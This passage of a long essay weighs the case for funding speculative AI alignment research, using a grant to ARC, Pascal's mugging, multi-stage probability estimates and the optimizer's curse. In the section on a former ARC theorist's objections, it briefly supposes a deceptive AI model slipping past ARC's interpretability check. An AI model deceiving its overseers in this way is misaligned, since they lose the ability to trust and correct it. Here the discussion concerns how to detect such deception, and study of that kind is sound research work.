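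The verdict can depend on whether one judges a single grant or the whole effort. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad, 2025) quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggested 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound on a plausible chance that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert an AI catastrophe. That is ten times Lewis's line. If every dollar contributed equally, $1 million would buy only a 1 in 100 million chance, which is far below the line and 4,000 times smaller than the worked grant's chance. Greaves and MacAskill defend such spending "at the societal level", where their figure is well above the risks that people reduce by wearing a helmet or a seat belt.

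Adding up contributions helps only if the contributions achieve something. A million people who give their wallets to the same liar achieve no more than one person does. A funder also has to consider whether others will contribute. If the program could achieve nothing without its full $100 million, the grant in the worked example would be useless unless someone supplied the other $99 million.

### Payoffs that grow to fit the odds

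Bostrom's mugger hears Pascal's odds, then promises enough happy days to outweigh them. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page describes a penalty that would stop him by setting the chance that someone can affect 10ⁿ people at roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. A promise to affect ten times as many people is then ten times less credible, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

According to the topic page, Pascal's mugging doesn't seem to affect the case for AI safety research. That conclusion is a little quick for a funder who adopts this penalty. Before looking at any evidence, the funder should put the chance of deciding the fate of 8 billion people at about 1 in 8 billion. The worked grant's chance of 1 in 25,000 is 320,000 times higher. Evidence could well justify the higher figure, since AI companies are openly trying to build superhuman systems and few funders pay for backup plans. A mugger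 can't point to anything similar, but the funder still has to argue that the evidence is strong enough.

A listener should worry when the promised payoff increases whenever the odds get worse, but high stakes alone aren't suspicious. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, complained that people dismiss arguments for resembling Pascal's wager without checking whether the probabilities are small. An asteroid on course for Earth would threaten everyone alive, and nobody would call it a mugging if astronomers asked for money to deflect it.

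Some arguments about existential risk offset low odds with ever larger payoffs. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01% chance to an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. That leaves 10⁴⁸ people in expectation, so lowering extinction risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁸ lives. The blogger adds that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of some method for multiplying happy minds exponentially would produce a far larger number. If an argument can always raise the payoff in this way, lowering the odds will not defeat it.

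A commenter on Lewis's post describes how the same thing can happen in a debate. One speaker claims a 1% chance of an enormous outcome. The other spends a minute arguing it down to 0.1% and another arguing it down to 0.01%, and has five more arguments of similar quality but no time to present them. The first speaker answers that the expected value is still huge. A sensible listener would guess that the remaining arguments would lower the estimate further, to one in a billion if each also removed a factor of ten.

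Whether the person making the claim stands to gain is a poorer guide to telling a long shot from a mugging. The mugger gains, but so do alignment researchers who receive grants and astronomers who are paid to track asteroids. Wilkinson's speculative physics project is at least as fanatical a gamble as the mugger's offer, even though it doesn't depend on deception. A claimant's interest justifies checking the numbers but not rejecting them.

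Christiano's example is sound in this respect because he doesn't inflate the payoff to compensate for the low odds, but a funder could still misuse it. Suppose the funder accepts that takeover risk is 5% instead of 20%, finds the grant no longer looks worthwhile, and only then adds trillions of future people to the benefits. Future people may well belong in the calculation, but if so, the funder should have counted them from the start.

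### Cohen and Thorstad

Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, thinks some AI safety organisations are in the mugger's position. In *Pascal's mugging and AI safety*, he imagines a stranger who claims to be a stranded alien and asks for $20 to repair his ship, promising to return with a bazillion dollars' worth of resources. If everyone on a planet accepted such offers, they would spend everything on con artists. Cohen prefers to reply that he would gladly help a real alien, which is why he can't waste the money on someone who looks human and offers no evidence.

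He applies this to institutes that work on AI safety without building AI, which he says have accomplished nothing. In an exchange with a reader, he breaks the case for funding them into a huge benefit, a "small but not tiny" chance of catastrophe, and a tiny chance that these particular researchers will prevent it. The reader answers that someone who doubts the researchers' plans can decline to fund them, and that this would be an ordinary disagreement about the odds.

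The reader has the stronger argument. Multiplying small chances is valid, and the worked grant's 1 in 250 chance for the whole program is such a product, with no factor below 10%. Cohen's product is tiny because he assumes that one of its factors is tiny, and a poor record at some institutes doesn't show that this factor is tiny for all of them. He advises spending money on whatever is likely to have the highest return, such as safety work by people who build AI. That is also good advice for an expected-value funder, and it could rule out the worked grant without any appeal to Pascal's mugging.

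Thorstad objects to how people choose the probabilities. He describes a "nontrivial probability gambit," in which someone defends an implausible claim by giving it a probability such as 1% without new evidence, then relies on the size of the stakes to make the case. His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will soon fall dramatically and stay low for a very long time. In the versions behind the largest estimates of the future's value, the risk per century drops by four or five orders of magnitude and stays there for a million years or more.

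Thorstad compares this with a "time of carols", a future in which everyone must listen to endless Christmas carols. He would happily give that a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Since incompatible claims about the future can't all be true, no more than a hundred of them can have a 1% chance each, and most must have far less. Repeating the gambit within an argument also makes the argument's conclusion much less probable. If an argument needs two independent claims at 1% each, its chance is 1 in 10,000, and a dozen such claims reduce it to 1 in 10²⁴.

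Chappell, whom Thorstad uses as an example, replied that Thorstad had misread him. His point was that a hypothesis can matter a great deal to expected value even if it is probably false, so showing that the arguments for it are inconclusive doesn't make it irrelevant. He also denied that Thorstad's low starting probabilities are the default that everyone else must argue against. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already understand how uncertainty works, and that he leaves them to decide how badly the arguments fare. Another commenter pointed out that people generally want humanity to survive and will work towards it, which makes a lasting fall in risk much more likely than compulsory carols.

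Chappell is right that "probably false" doesn't refute a bet that needs only a 1% chance. But someone still has to give reasons for the 1%, and Thorstad's complaint about this is fair. A funder who counts only people alive today can ignore the time of perils, which concerns the value of the distant future, but still needs those reasons. Saying that ARC must surely have at least a 1% chance would repeat the gambit. Christiano goes further by arguing for each of the two bets his plan depends on. If the right figure were 1% and nothing else changed, the grant in the worked example would have a 1 in 250,000 chance of making the difference, still above Lewis's line. At 0.1%, the chance would be 1 in 2.5 million.

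The table compares the worked grant with Bostrom's mugger and with a vote in an electorate of 10 million.

| Feature | The mugger | A vote | The worked grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of making the difference | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 25,000 |
| Compared with one in a million | 10 billion times smaller | Equal or up to 10 times smaller | 40 times larger |
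| Support for the number | None | Statistical models of elections | One expert's judgment and a stipulated budget |
| Effect of all contributions together | None, if he is lying | They decide the election | The program cuts takeover risk by 0.4 percentage points |
| Payoff raised to offset low odds | Yes | No | No, unless the funder adds future people later to rescue the grant |
| Claimant gains | Yes | Yes, the candidate | Yes, the researchers |

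## How odds can be justified for research without precedent

Nobody has finished a program like ARC's, so there is no success rate to look up. Anyone who gives it a 5% chance instead of 0.05% has to support the number some other way. They can estimate the chance that each step succeeds and multiply those chances, rely on the judgment of people who know the work, check how accurate such people's past forecasts were, or start from how often comparable efforts have succeeded.

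### Multiplying the stages

If a program needs several things to go right, its chance of success is the chance of the first, times the chance of the next given that the first went right, and so on. For three stages,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

For ARC, the calculation might be

0.90 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.108.

Here 0.90 is the chance that good explanations exist and 0.40 is the chance that finding them is feasible. These are Christiano's two bets, and both numbers fit what he says about them. The other two numbers are invented: 0.60 for the chance that the method then works for models trained on real-world data, and 0.50 for the chance that ARC finishes before superhuman AI arrives. The product, 10.8%, is close to his 10%, but this doesn't confirm his estimate, because other guesses would have looked just as reasonable. For example, taking 0.1 off each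 of the four numbers gives 4.8%.

The method becomes less reliable as the number of stages grows. If a program has ten stages, a typical chance of 74% per stage gives 5% overall, 63% gives 1%, and 50% gives 0.1%. Few people can tell a 74% chance from a 63% chance for research that nobody has tried, yet that difference changes the overall estimate fivefold. Caution also lowers the estimate, because a forecaster who is reluctant to call any stage 95% likely may write 60% for all ten, which gives 0.6% overall.

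Ignoring the links between stages can distort the estimate even more. Suppose each of ten stages has a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But the stages of one program often depend on the same unknown fact, such as how hard neural networks are to explain. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each stage has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Each stage still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is now about 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or 17%, which is almost 180 times higher.

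Yudkowsky named this kind of error in *The multiple stage fallacy*. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets had Trump at 75%. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky guesses that Silver had judged the later stages by picturing Trump as he was in 2015, rather than as a candidate who had already won the earlier stages.

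Kaufman still thinks the method is good, because it makes a forecaster think about every step and guards against the planning fallacy. He had used it to decide whether to sign up for cryonics. He wanted the answer to be yes, but the product came out too low.

### A forecast below 1%

The best-known recent use of the method in AI forecasting is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions:

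0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.004.

The first five numbers are the chances of getting the algorithms, fast learning, low running costs, cheap robots, and enough chips and power. They multiply to about 1%. The other five are the chances that regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression don't derail progress, and they multiply to 38%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They believed they had avoided the usual mistakes because they had looked for alternative routes and had estimated each probability assuming the earlier conditions were met.

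Critics disputed both points. One argued that some of the conditions weren't necessary, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of computing power. Another thought the first five conditions were aspects of a single trend and should rise or fall together. The same critic noticed that the model included five events that could derail AI and none that could speed it up. Adding three accelerating events raised the total from 0.4% to about 14% if each had a 5% chance, or to about 3% if each had a 1% chance. One of the paper's authors agreed that adding such events was very reasonable.

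The forecast can't be scored until 2043, but most forecasters' estimates have moved far from it. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that, as of February 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Metaculus doesn't require AI that does nearly all work for $25 an hour, so the two forecasts don't directly contradict each other. But both can be right only if AI that meets the Metaculus standard by 2033 has less than a 2% chance of becoming that cheap and capable in the following ten years. The supply of computing power, one of the ten conditions, has also grown quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI data showing that global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months.

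A funder who multiplies the probabilities of each stage of an alignment program could make the same mistakes. The list of stages is more useful than the resulting estimate because it lets people say exactly where they disagree.

### What informed people disagree about

Christiano's 10% is a normal estimate inside ARC. According to a theorist who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025, his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance. He gives them about 0%, and left because he had become so sceptical. People with access to the same work therefore disagree by at least a factor of ten.

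Both numbers have problems. The theorist believes his former colleagues would work on something else if they shared his pessimism. Doubters leave an organisation like this, so the average estimate of those who stay will be too high even if everyone is honest. Christiano also has to recruit for the program. He passed up many other options to lead it, which is good evidence that he believes his number, but not that it is right.

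The theorist's own figure is also suspect, because he chose it partly for what it would commit him to. He writes that, given the stakes, if he gave any higher probability he "would just Pascal-mug [himself] into working at ARC".

His objections are more useful than his estimate of the odds. One is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model that reads "Barack" continues with "Obama" because of American history, and ARC's method would have to accept this as a brute fact about the training data. But if the method can accept brute facts, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as one, in which case a deceptive model would pass.

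Another objection is that a search that rewards deeper explanations could run out of compute before it reaches the part of the network responsible for deception. For example, a model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both, and the search could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory. When the theorist left, he knew of no good plan for solving either problem.

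Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything a network computes with a single explanation roughly as large as the network, taking only simple facts about the outside data as given. The fact about Obama is simple enough, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it can't be taken as given. Christiano admits that the change makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious. The theorist answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to comment, so his 0% estimate applies to an earlier version of the plan.

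The objection about brute facts applies mainly to the 0.60 in the four-stage calculation, the chance that the method works for models trained on real-world data. Cutting it to 0.20 lowers the total from 10.8% to 3.6%. Lowering the total to 0.05% through that stage alone would require cutting it to about 0.3%. The theorist suspects that parts of the agenda are impossible, but most of his concerns are that it is extremely ambitious and that ARC had very little to show for it. These doubts support a low number, but hardly 0.3% for one stage. Making every stage four times less likely would also lower the total, to 0.04%. That position is coherent, but it requires separate reasons for pessimism at each stage.

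A funder who can't tell who is right might average the estimates. If "about 0%" means 0.01%, the ordinary average of that and 10% is 5%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.3%. The ordinary average is correct for a funder who thinks each person is equally likely to be right. But it depends almost entirely on the optimist's estimate, so replacing 0.01% with 0.0001% would barely change it.

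### How well grantmakers forecast

Funders who make many forecasts can check whether the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, did this for Open Philanthropy, whose staff can attach predictions to each grant they recommend. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false.

Of the 44 predictions with a stated chance of 10% or less, five came true, and the average stated chance was 6%. Of the 42 predictions between 10 and 20%, ten came true. These results don't suggest that grantmakers exaggerate small chances. But five out of 44 is a small sample, and Prieto's method gives a 90% interval of about 6% to 22% for the true rate. The staff did worst when they were most confident, since only five of their eight predictions above 90% came true.

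The staff were not as good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.217. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, and the person who made a prediction usually scored it too.

The charity evaluator GiveWell found a similar pattern in a newer check, *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), when 198 of 660 forecasts had resolved. Events given a 10 to 20% chance had an average forecast of 17%, and 25% of them happened. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, which is worrying for a program that has to beat a deadline.

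These records are only loosely relevant to ARC, because the forecasts were mostly about things like whether a grantee would hire staff or the funder would want to renew a grant. Nobody has a comparable record for major breakthroughs. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score. Peter Hurford, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who could compare the results of hits-based funders with those of more cautious ones. He gave up on the original plan in August 2017, because most large foundations had no public digital grant records and the rest usually had none from before 2000.

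Individual forecasts about AI research are precise, but there are too few to judge how accurate the forecasters are. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, but 60% forecasts should fail 40% of the time, so this one miss is almost no evidence about the forecaster's accuracy.

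A prediction market on ARC's program would let outsiders bet against its leaders, but it would be a poor guide to very small chances. Suppose a contract pays $1 if ARC succeeds within five years and trades at 5 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 1% can bet against it by putting up 95 cents, and expect to get back 99 cents on average. That is a gain of about 4% over five years, less than most savings accounts pay, so the price could stay at 5 cents even if every trader thought the chance was 1%.

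### Which efforts count as comparable

A sceptic would start from the success rate of similar efforts and ask for evidence before raising the estimate. People disagree about which efforts are similar. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano uses the history of mathematics as his comparison, in which people have eventually explained the surprises they found.

An explanation in this sense doesn't have to be a proof. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), but a simple argument that treats the primes as if they were scattered at random predicts it. The former ARC theorist's possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which is about grids filled with 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC may also have only a few years to find its explanations, while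 mathematicians had centuries. The history of mathematics is therefore much better evidence that explanations exist than that ARC will find them in time.

Another critic compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who believes that his ideas about cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple rules) will lead to a theory of all physics. The critic thought ARC's ideas were useful but saw little evidence to justify basing such a large plan on them. An ARC researcher said this was probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and conceded that ARC does look like Wolfram to many outsiders.

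The estimated chance of success depends heavily on which past cases are used for comparison. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from few cases, puts the chance of success next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. If the comparison is with eight ambitious alignment programs that have all failed so far, the rule gives 10%. With 98 failed theories of everything it gives 1%, and with 998 it gives 0.1%. If the comparison is with surprising mathematical results that people eventually explained, it gives close to 100%. The failure counts are invented, but there is no agreed list from which to take real ones.

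Evidence from the program itself can help settle the odds. To move from a sceptical 0.1% to 5%, a funder needs evidence about 53 times as likely to appear if the program is going to succeed as if it is going to fail. Suppose a program that will succeed has an 80% chance of reaching a milestone, and one that will fail has a 20% chance. Reaching the milestone multiplies the odds of success by four, so reaching three independent milestones like this would raise 0.1% to 6%. Missing one would lower Christiano's 10% to 2.7%.

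ARC has some tests of this kind. It is running a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its algorithms for networks with random weights. Progress there would be fairly weak evidence, since trained networks are the hard case. A better test is AlgZoo, a set of very small trained networks that ARC can't yet fully explain. Christiano says that explaining them would be a huge milestone. The former ARC theorist wrote in 2025 that he would be extremely impressed and surprised by a single method that explained several small networks doing different tasks, and that it would give him hope for realistic cases. Christiano, an optimist, and the theorist, a sceptic, thus agree that much the same result should raise the odds.

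### How much the number matters

Current evidence is better at distinguishing 5% from 0.05% than 5% from 1%. An estimate of 0.05% requires either a nearly fatal objection to one stage or strong doubts about all of them, and the published critiques mostly describe hard problems without showing that they are insoluble. There is no comparable reason to reject 1%. A long record wouldn't help much either, because it takes so many failures to rule out a small chance of success. The table shows, for each chance of success, how many similar programs would have to fail in a row before a run that long had less than a 5% chance of happening. It also shows the worked grant's chance of making the difference if only the program's chance of success changes.

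| Program's chance of success | Failures in a row needed to cast doubt on it | Grant's chance of making the difference | Value compared with the 10% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 |
| 5% | 59 | 1 in 50,000 | 1/2 |
| 1% | 299 | 1 in 250,000 | 1/10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1/100 |

The grant's value falls in direct proportion to the odds, so lower odds can change a funder's decision. If a rival grant is worth a fifth as much as this one at Christiano's 10%, this one is still the better choice at 5%, but the rival is better at 1%. A funder who picked ARC because its estimate looked the most promising would also need to lower all of these figures.

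A funder who can't choose between 5%, 1% and 0.1%, and doesn't want to work with the whole range, could give them equal weight. The average is about 2%, which gives the grant a chance of about 1 in 123,000. Dropping the 5% lowers the average to 0.55% and the grant's chance to about 1 in 455,000, while dropping the 0.1% instead raises the average only to 3%. The grant's expected value therefore depends much more on how much weight the optimists deserve than on whether the pessimists' figure should be 0.1% or zero.

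## Why the most promising estimate is usually too high

Funders usually compare several programs and back the one with the highest estimated value. The estimate for the chosen program is too high on average, even if the people who made the estimates were unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

### How choosing creates the error

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each option, with errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero. The standard deviation is 1, so about two-thirds of the errors fall between -1 and 1. Each estimate is zero on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

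The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. If they are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported a shortfall of 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on the same problem independently, points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest estimate isn't necessarily a bad decision. It is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally reliable, but it's a mistake to expect the option to be as good as its estimate. That mistake can mislead a funder who compares the winner with something outside the ranking, such as malaria nets. If some estimates are less reliable than others, the funder may also pick the wrong option.

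### The correction

The remedy is to combine the estimate with what the funder would have expected before seeing it, known as the prior. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the formula is

corrected value = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean).

A variance is the square of a standard deviation. The prior variance measures how much the options really differ, and the error variance measures how far the estimates tend to be from the true values. The fraction in square brackets is the share of an option's apparent lead over the average that the funder should believe.

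Suppose a funder compares 20 alignment agendas whose true values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, in some unit of good done per dollar. The funder's estimates miss by a standard deviation of 2, so they have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages

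1 + 1.87 × 2.24 = 5.2.

The funder should believe 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of that lead:

1 + 0.2 × (5.2 − 1) = 1.8.

So the funder expects 5.2 and gets 1.8. Choosing at random would yield an average of only 1, but the best of the 20 agendas is worth about 2.9. A longer list makes the exaggeration worse. With 100 agendas, the top estimate averages 6.6, while the agenda with that estimate is worth 2.1.

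Now suppose the funder can also support a better-studied agenda, with an estimate of 2.5 and an error of only 0.5. The fraction is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and the corrected value is 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.2. This is higher than the speculative agenda's corrected value, although the better-studied agenda's estimate is less than half as high. The speculative agenda would need an estimate of 7 to reach the same corrected value.

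Selection can also happen before a funder sees any numbers, as when ARC's doubters leave and its optimists stay.

Errors that all the estimates share do less damage. If a funder assumes a takeover risk of 20% when the truth is 5%, every alignment agenda looks too valuable by about the same factor, and their ranking doesn't change. But if the funder is choosing between alignment and pandemic preparedness, the same error may be the reason it chooses alignment.

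### Why speculative work suffers most

An estimate based on little evidence is more likely to be far too high. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a funder choosing among 30 charitable projects whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the 15 well-studied projects and 200 for the 15 speculative ones. The speculative projects were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate in 93% of the simulations, and it was usually the wrong choice. A funder who ignored the speculative projects and chose the well-studied one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as a funder who chose the highest estimate overall.

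The formula multiplies the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. With this correction, the funder chose a well-studied project 90% of the time and was right about 75% of the time. The discount depends on the size of the errors relative to the real differences between projects. If the true effects of the speculative projects had also varied four times as much, the formula would have multiplied their estimates by 0.8 too.

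Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results* gives a similar example with medical trials. If the noise in a trial is as large as the real differences between treatments, a reader should believe half of a treatment's apparent lead. If the noise is three times as large, the reader should believe a tenth. Neyman then supposes that the noisily tested treatments are better on average by one standard deviation. Even so, the best-looking of a thousand well-tested treatments will very probably look better after correction than the best-looking of a thousand noisily tested ones.

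Estimates of small probabilities can also be too high on average, even when we don't choose the highest one. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, notes that people may be as likely to overestimate a tiny chance by a factor of ten as to underestimate it by the same factor. The overestimates would then raise the average more than the underestimates lower it. If an alignment program has a 1% chance of success, and a forecaster is equally likely to say 10% or 0.1%, the average forecast is about 5%.

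### When a few successes do most of the good

Hits-based giving assumes that the value of projects is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If that is right, a very high estimate is more believable, because some projects really are enormously valuable.

The errors could be heavy-tailed too. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. A measured gain of 2% is persuasive, but a gain of 50% probably means someone set the test up wrongly. When extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, a higher estimate can be a reason to expect a lower true value.

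The 20 agendas can show both effects. Suppose 5% of agendas are exceptionally good or bad, and their true values have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. Or suppose 5% of estimates are badly wrong, with an error of 20 instead of 2. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture to imitate a heavy-tailed distribution. The table gives the corrected value of an agenda under each assumption.

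| Estimate | Normal values and errors | 5% of agendas exceptional | 5% of estimates badly wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 9.4 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 19.3 | 1.0 | 7.4 |

Heavy tails hardly change how a funder should interpret an estimate of 5.2, but they matter enormously for an estimate of 10. If some agendas are exceptional and no estimates are badly wrong, the funder should discount the estimate of 10 only slightly. If no agendas are exceptional and some estimates are badly wrong, the funder should treat the agenda as about average.

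A reader of Neyman's post argued that noise hardly matters in charity, because the best projects are so far ahead of the rest that ordinary errors couldn't hide their lead. Neyman replied that people often don't know how noisy a measurement is. In one of his models, where the amount of noise is unknown, the most persuasive result is 2.8 standard deviations above average, and even that should raise a reader's estimate of the true value to only 0.57 above average. A higher result is mostly evidence that the trial was unreliable.

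Neyman leaves open what this means for funding speculative alignment research, but the table's last column is probably the closest match. A few agendas may be far more valuable than the rest, but their estimated values come from multiplying several rough guesses, so the errors can become very large. Even if hits exist, a hits-based funder therefore needs its errors to be smaller than the gap between a hit and an ordinary project.

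Heavy tails do strengthen the case for trying many things on a small scale. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) found that if most gains come from rare, large successes, tests with small samples can detect them. But a company can measure those gains directly, while an alignment funder has to rely on research milestones.

### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

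Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for this kind of correction in its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), five years before his essay on hits-based giving. He criticised donors who multiply rough guesses together and treat the result as a donation's expected value. Some had argued that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best, since "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

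Karnofsky's first objections were intuitive. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If they took the guess literally, they would let the child drown. Karnofsky also compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handled this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. The same rule would give the restaurants about 4.0 and 4.7 stars.

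Karnofsky applied the normal-distribution formula to charities. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. In a comment, Amodei wrote that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but that explicit calculations are usually a misleading way to pursue it because they are too hard to get right.

Karnofsky then applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. Suppose a person's past actions suggest a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mugger claims that handing over the money is worth X. The claim has so little behind it that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is

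[1 / (1 + X²)] × X = X / (X² + 1),

which is just under 1/X when X is large. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger weakens the case by promising more.

This depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 10, the corrected value would be X/101, and a claim of 1 million would still be worth about 9,900. If the standard deviation grew with the square root of X, the corrected value would level off just below 1. The formula discounts the mugger's claims so heavily because they grow much faster than the evidence for them. A vast claim with strong enough evidence could still keep a high value.

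The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but objected that a normal distribution is the wrong prior for a mugging. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that an action is worth more than 10 is about 1 in 10²³. Anyone who starts with this prior has almost ruled out enormous payoffs before hearing the mugger, and would also need extraordinary evidence to believe in a success like the Green Revolution.

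Russell's paper shows what happens without that assumption. It continues Bostrom's dialogue, and Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that he may misjudge how likely a mugger is to be honest. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can only guess which kind he has met. When he guesses the higher chance, the true average is about half of it. An offer that he values at 1.5 happy days is then worth only 0.75, so he should keep his wallet, which is worth one day to him. But an offer that he values at 100 days is still worth 50. Larger errors would require a larger discount, but it would still be finite. In Russell's example the errors concern only the mugger's honesty and don't grow with the payoff, so the mugger could always promise enough to overcome the discount.

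Correcting for error helps a funder whose estimates are too high, but it doesn't settle whether to accept a tiny chance of a vast payoff when the estimates are right.

### Where the prior comes from

BeerAdvocate can average all the beers on its site, but charities have no agreed comparison group, as Karnofsky admitted. He thought his intuition drew on far more information than any prior he could write down and justify, so he preferred to state the intuition openly and let others criticise it.

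The choice of prior can greatly change the answer. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, started with an estimate that treating a parasitic disease costs $100 per life saved, which he assumed was in the top 5% for cost-effectiveness. A typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Barry thought this was the main disagreement between GiveWell and the more optimistic group Giving What We Can.

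The funder with 20 agendas would face a similar problem. The estimates have a standard deviation of 2.24, which fits true values with a standard deviation of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2, but fits the reverse equally well. The funder sees only the estimates, so can't tell which case is real. In the second case, the agenda with the top estimate of 5.2 is worth 4.4, not 1.8, and easily beats the better-studied one.

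Luke Muehlhauser called the Bayesian correction "straightforward" in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Christian Smith, a former research analyst at GiveWell, disagrees in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that the correction may work very well for an organisation with plenty of data on its past estimates and their results. But nobody has rigorously measured the effects of most charitable programs, and many of the causes that interest effective altruists are new.

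The formula is simple, but it needs a prior that nobody has. Smith calls the usual substitutes "wrong-way reductions", the writer David Chapman's term for simple solutions that create a worse problem than the one they were meant to solve. One substitute is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but Smith objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." He doesn't think Karnofsky's intuitions are a real prior either, because anyone who could describe a real prior could also do the calculation. To show how unstable such numbers are, he tries to estimate the chance that someone will develop a computer emulation of a whole brain in his lifetime, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before settling on 1 in 1,000.

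Christian Smith suggests assessing a project with several models, asking experts who think in different ways, and favouring work whose results people can observe, but he doesn't offer a replacement formula.

He is right that a funder can't calculate the correction precisely for alignment research. But a funder who leaves the estimate alone is also assuming that it contains no error, which is the least believable assumption available. The funder can be fairly confident that the top estimate on a list is too high without knowing by how much. titotal cautions that trying to correct the estimate brings in new guesses and could make the ranking worse.

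### How funders allow for it

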